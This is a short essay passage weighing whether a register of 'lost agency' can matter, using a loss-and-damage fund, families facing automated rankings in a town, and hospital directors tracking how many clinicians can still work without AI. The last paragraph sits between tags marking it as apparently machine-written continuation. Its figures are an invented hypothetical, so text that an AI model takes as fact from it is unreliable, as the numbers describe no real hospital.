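Fourteen years after governments named non-economic losses, the fund they created has paid out nothing. A sceptic can take this as evidence that naming a kind of loss changes little unless somebody has to act on it. A register of lost agency would start from a weaker position, since no treaty mentions it and no government has pledged money for it.

This is largely right for people who depend on someone else to act. The families can't make the town hire anyone, however well an assessor documents what they lost. They need an enforceable duty, and a town could create one by requiring the supplier, in its next software contract, to explain any ranking within ten days. A register would help show which duties are worth writing down, but it can't replace them.

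The sceptic's point matters less when the people who keep the record can also act on it. The fund's board has to persuade other governments to pay, but the hospital's directors already control the staff rota and the training budget. If the register shows in 2029 that 14 clinicians can still work without AI and that the number is falling by two a year, the directors can schedule days without AI for the newcomers the following month.
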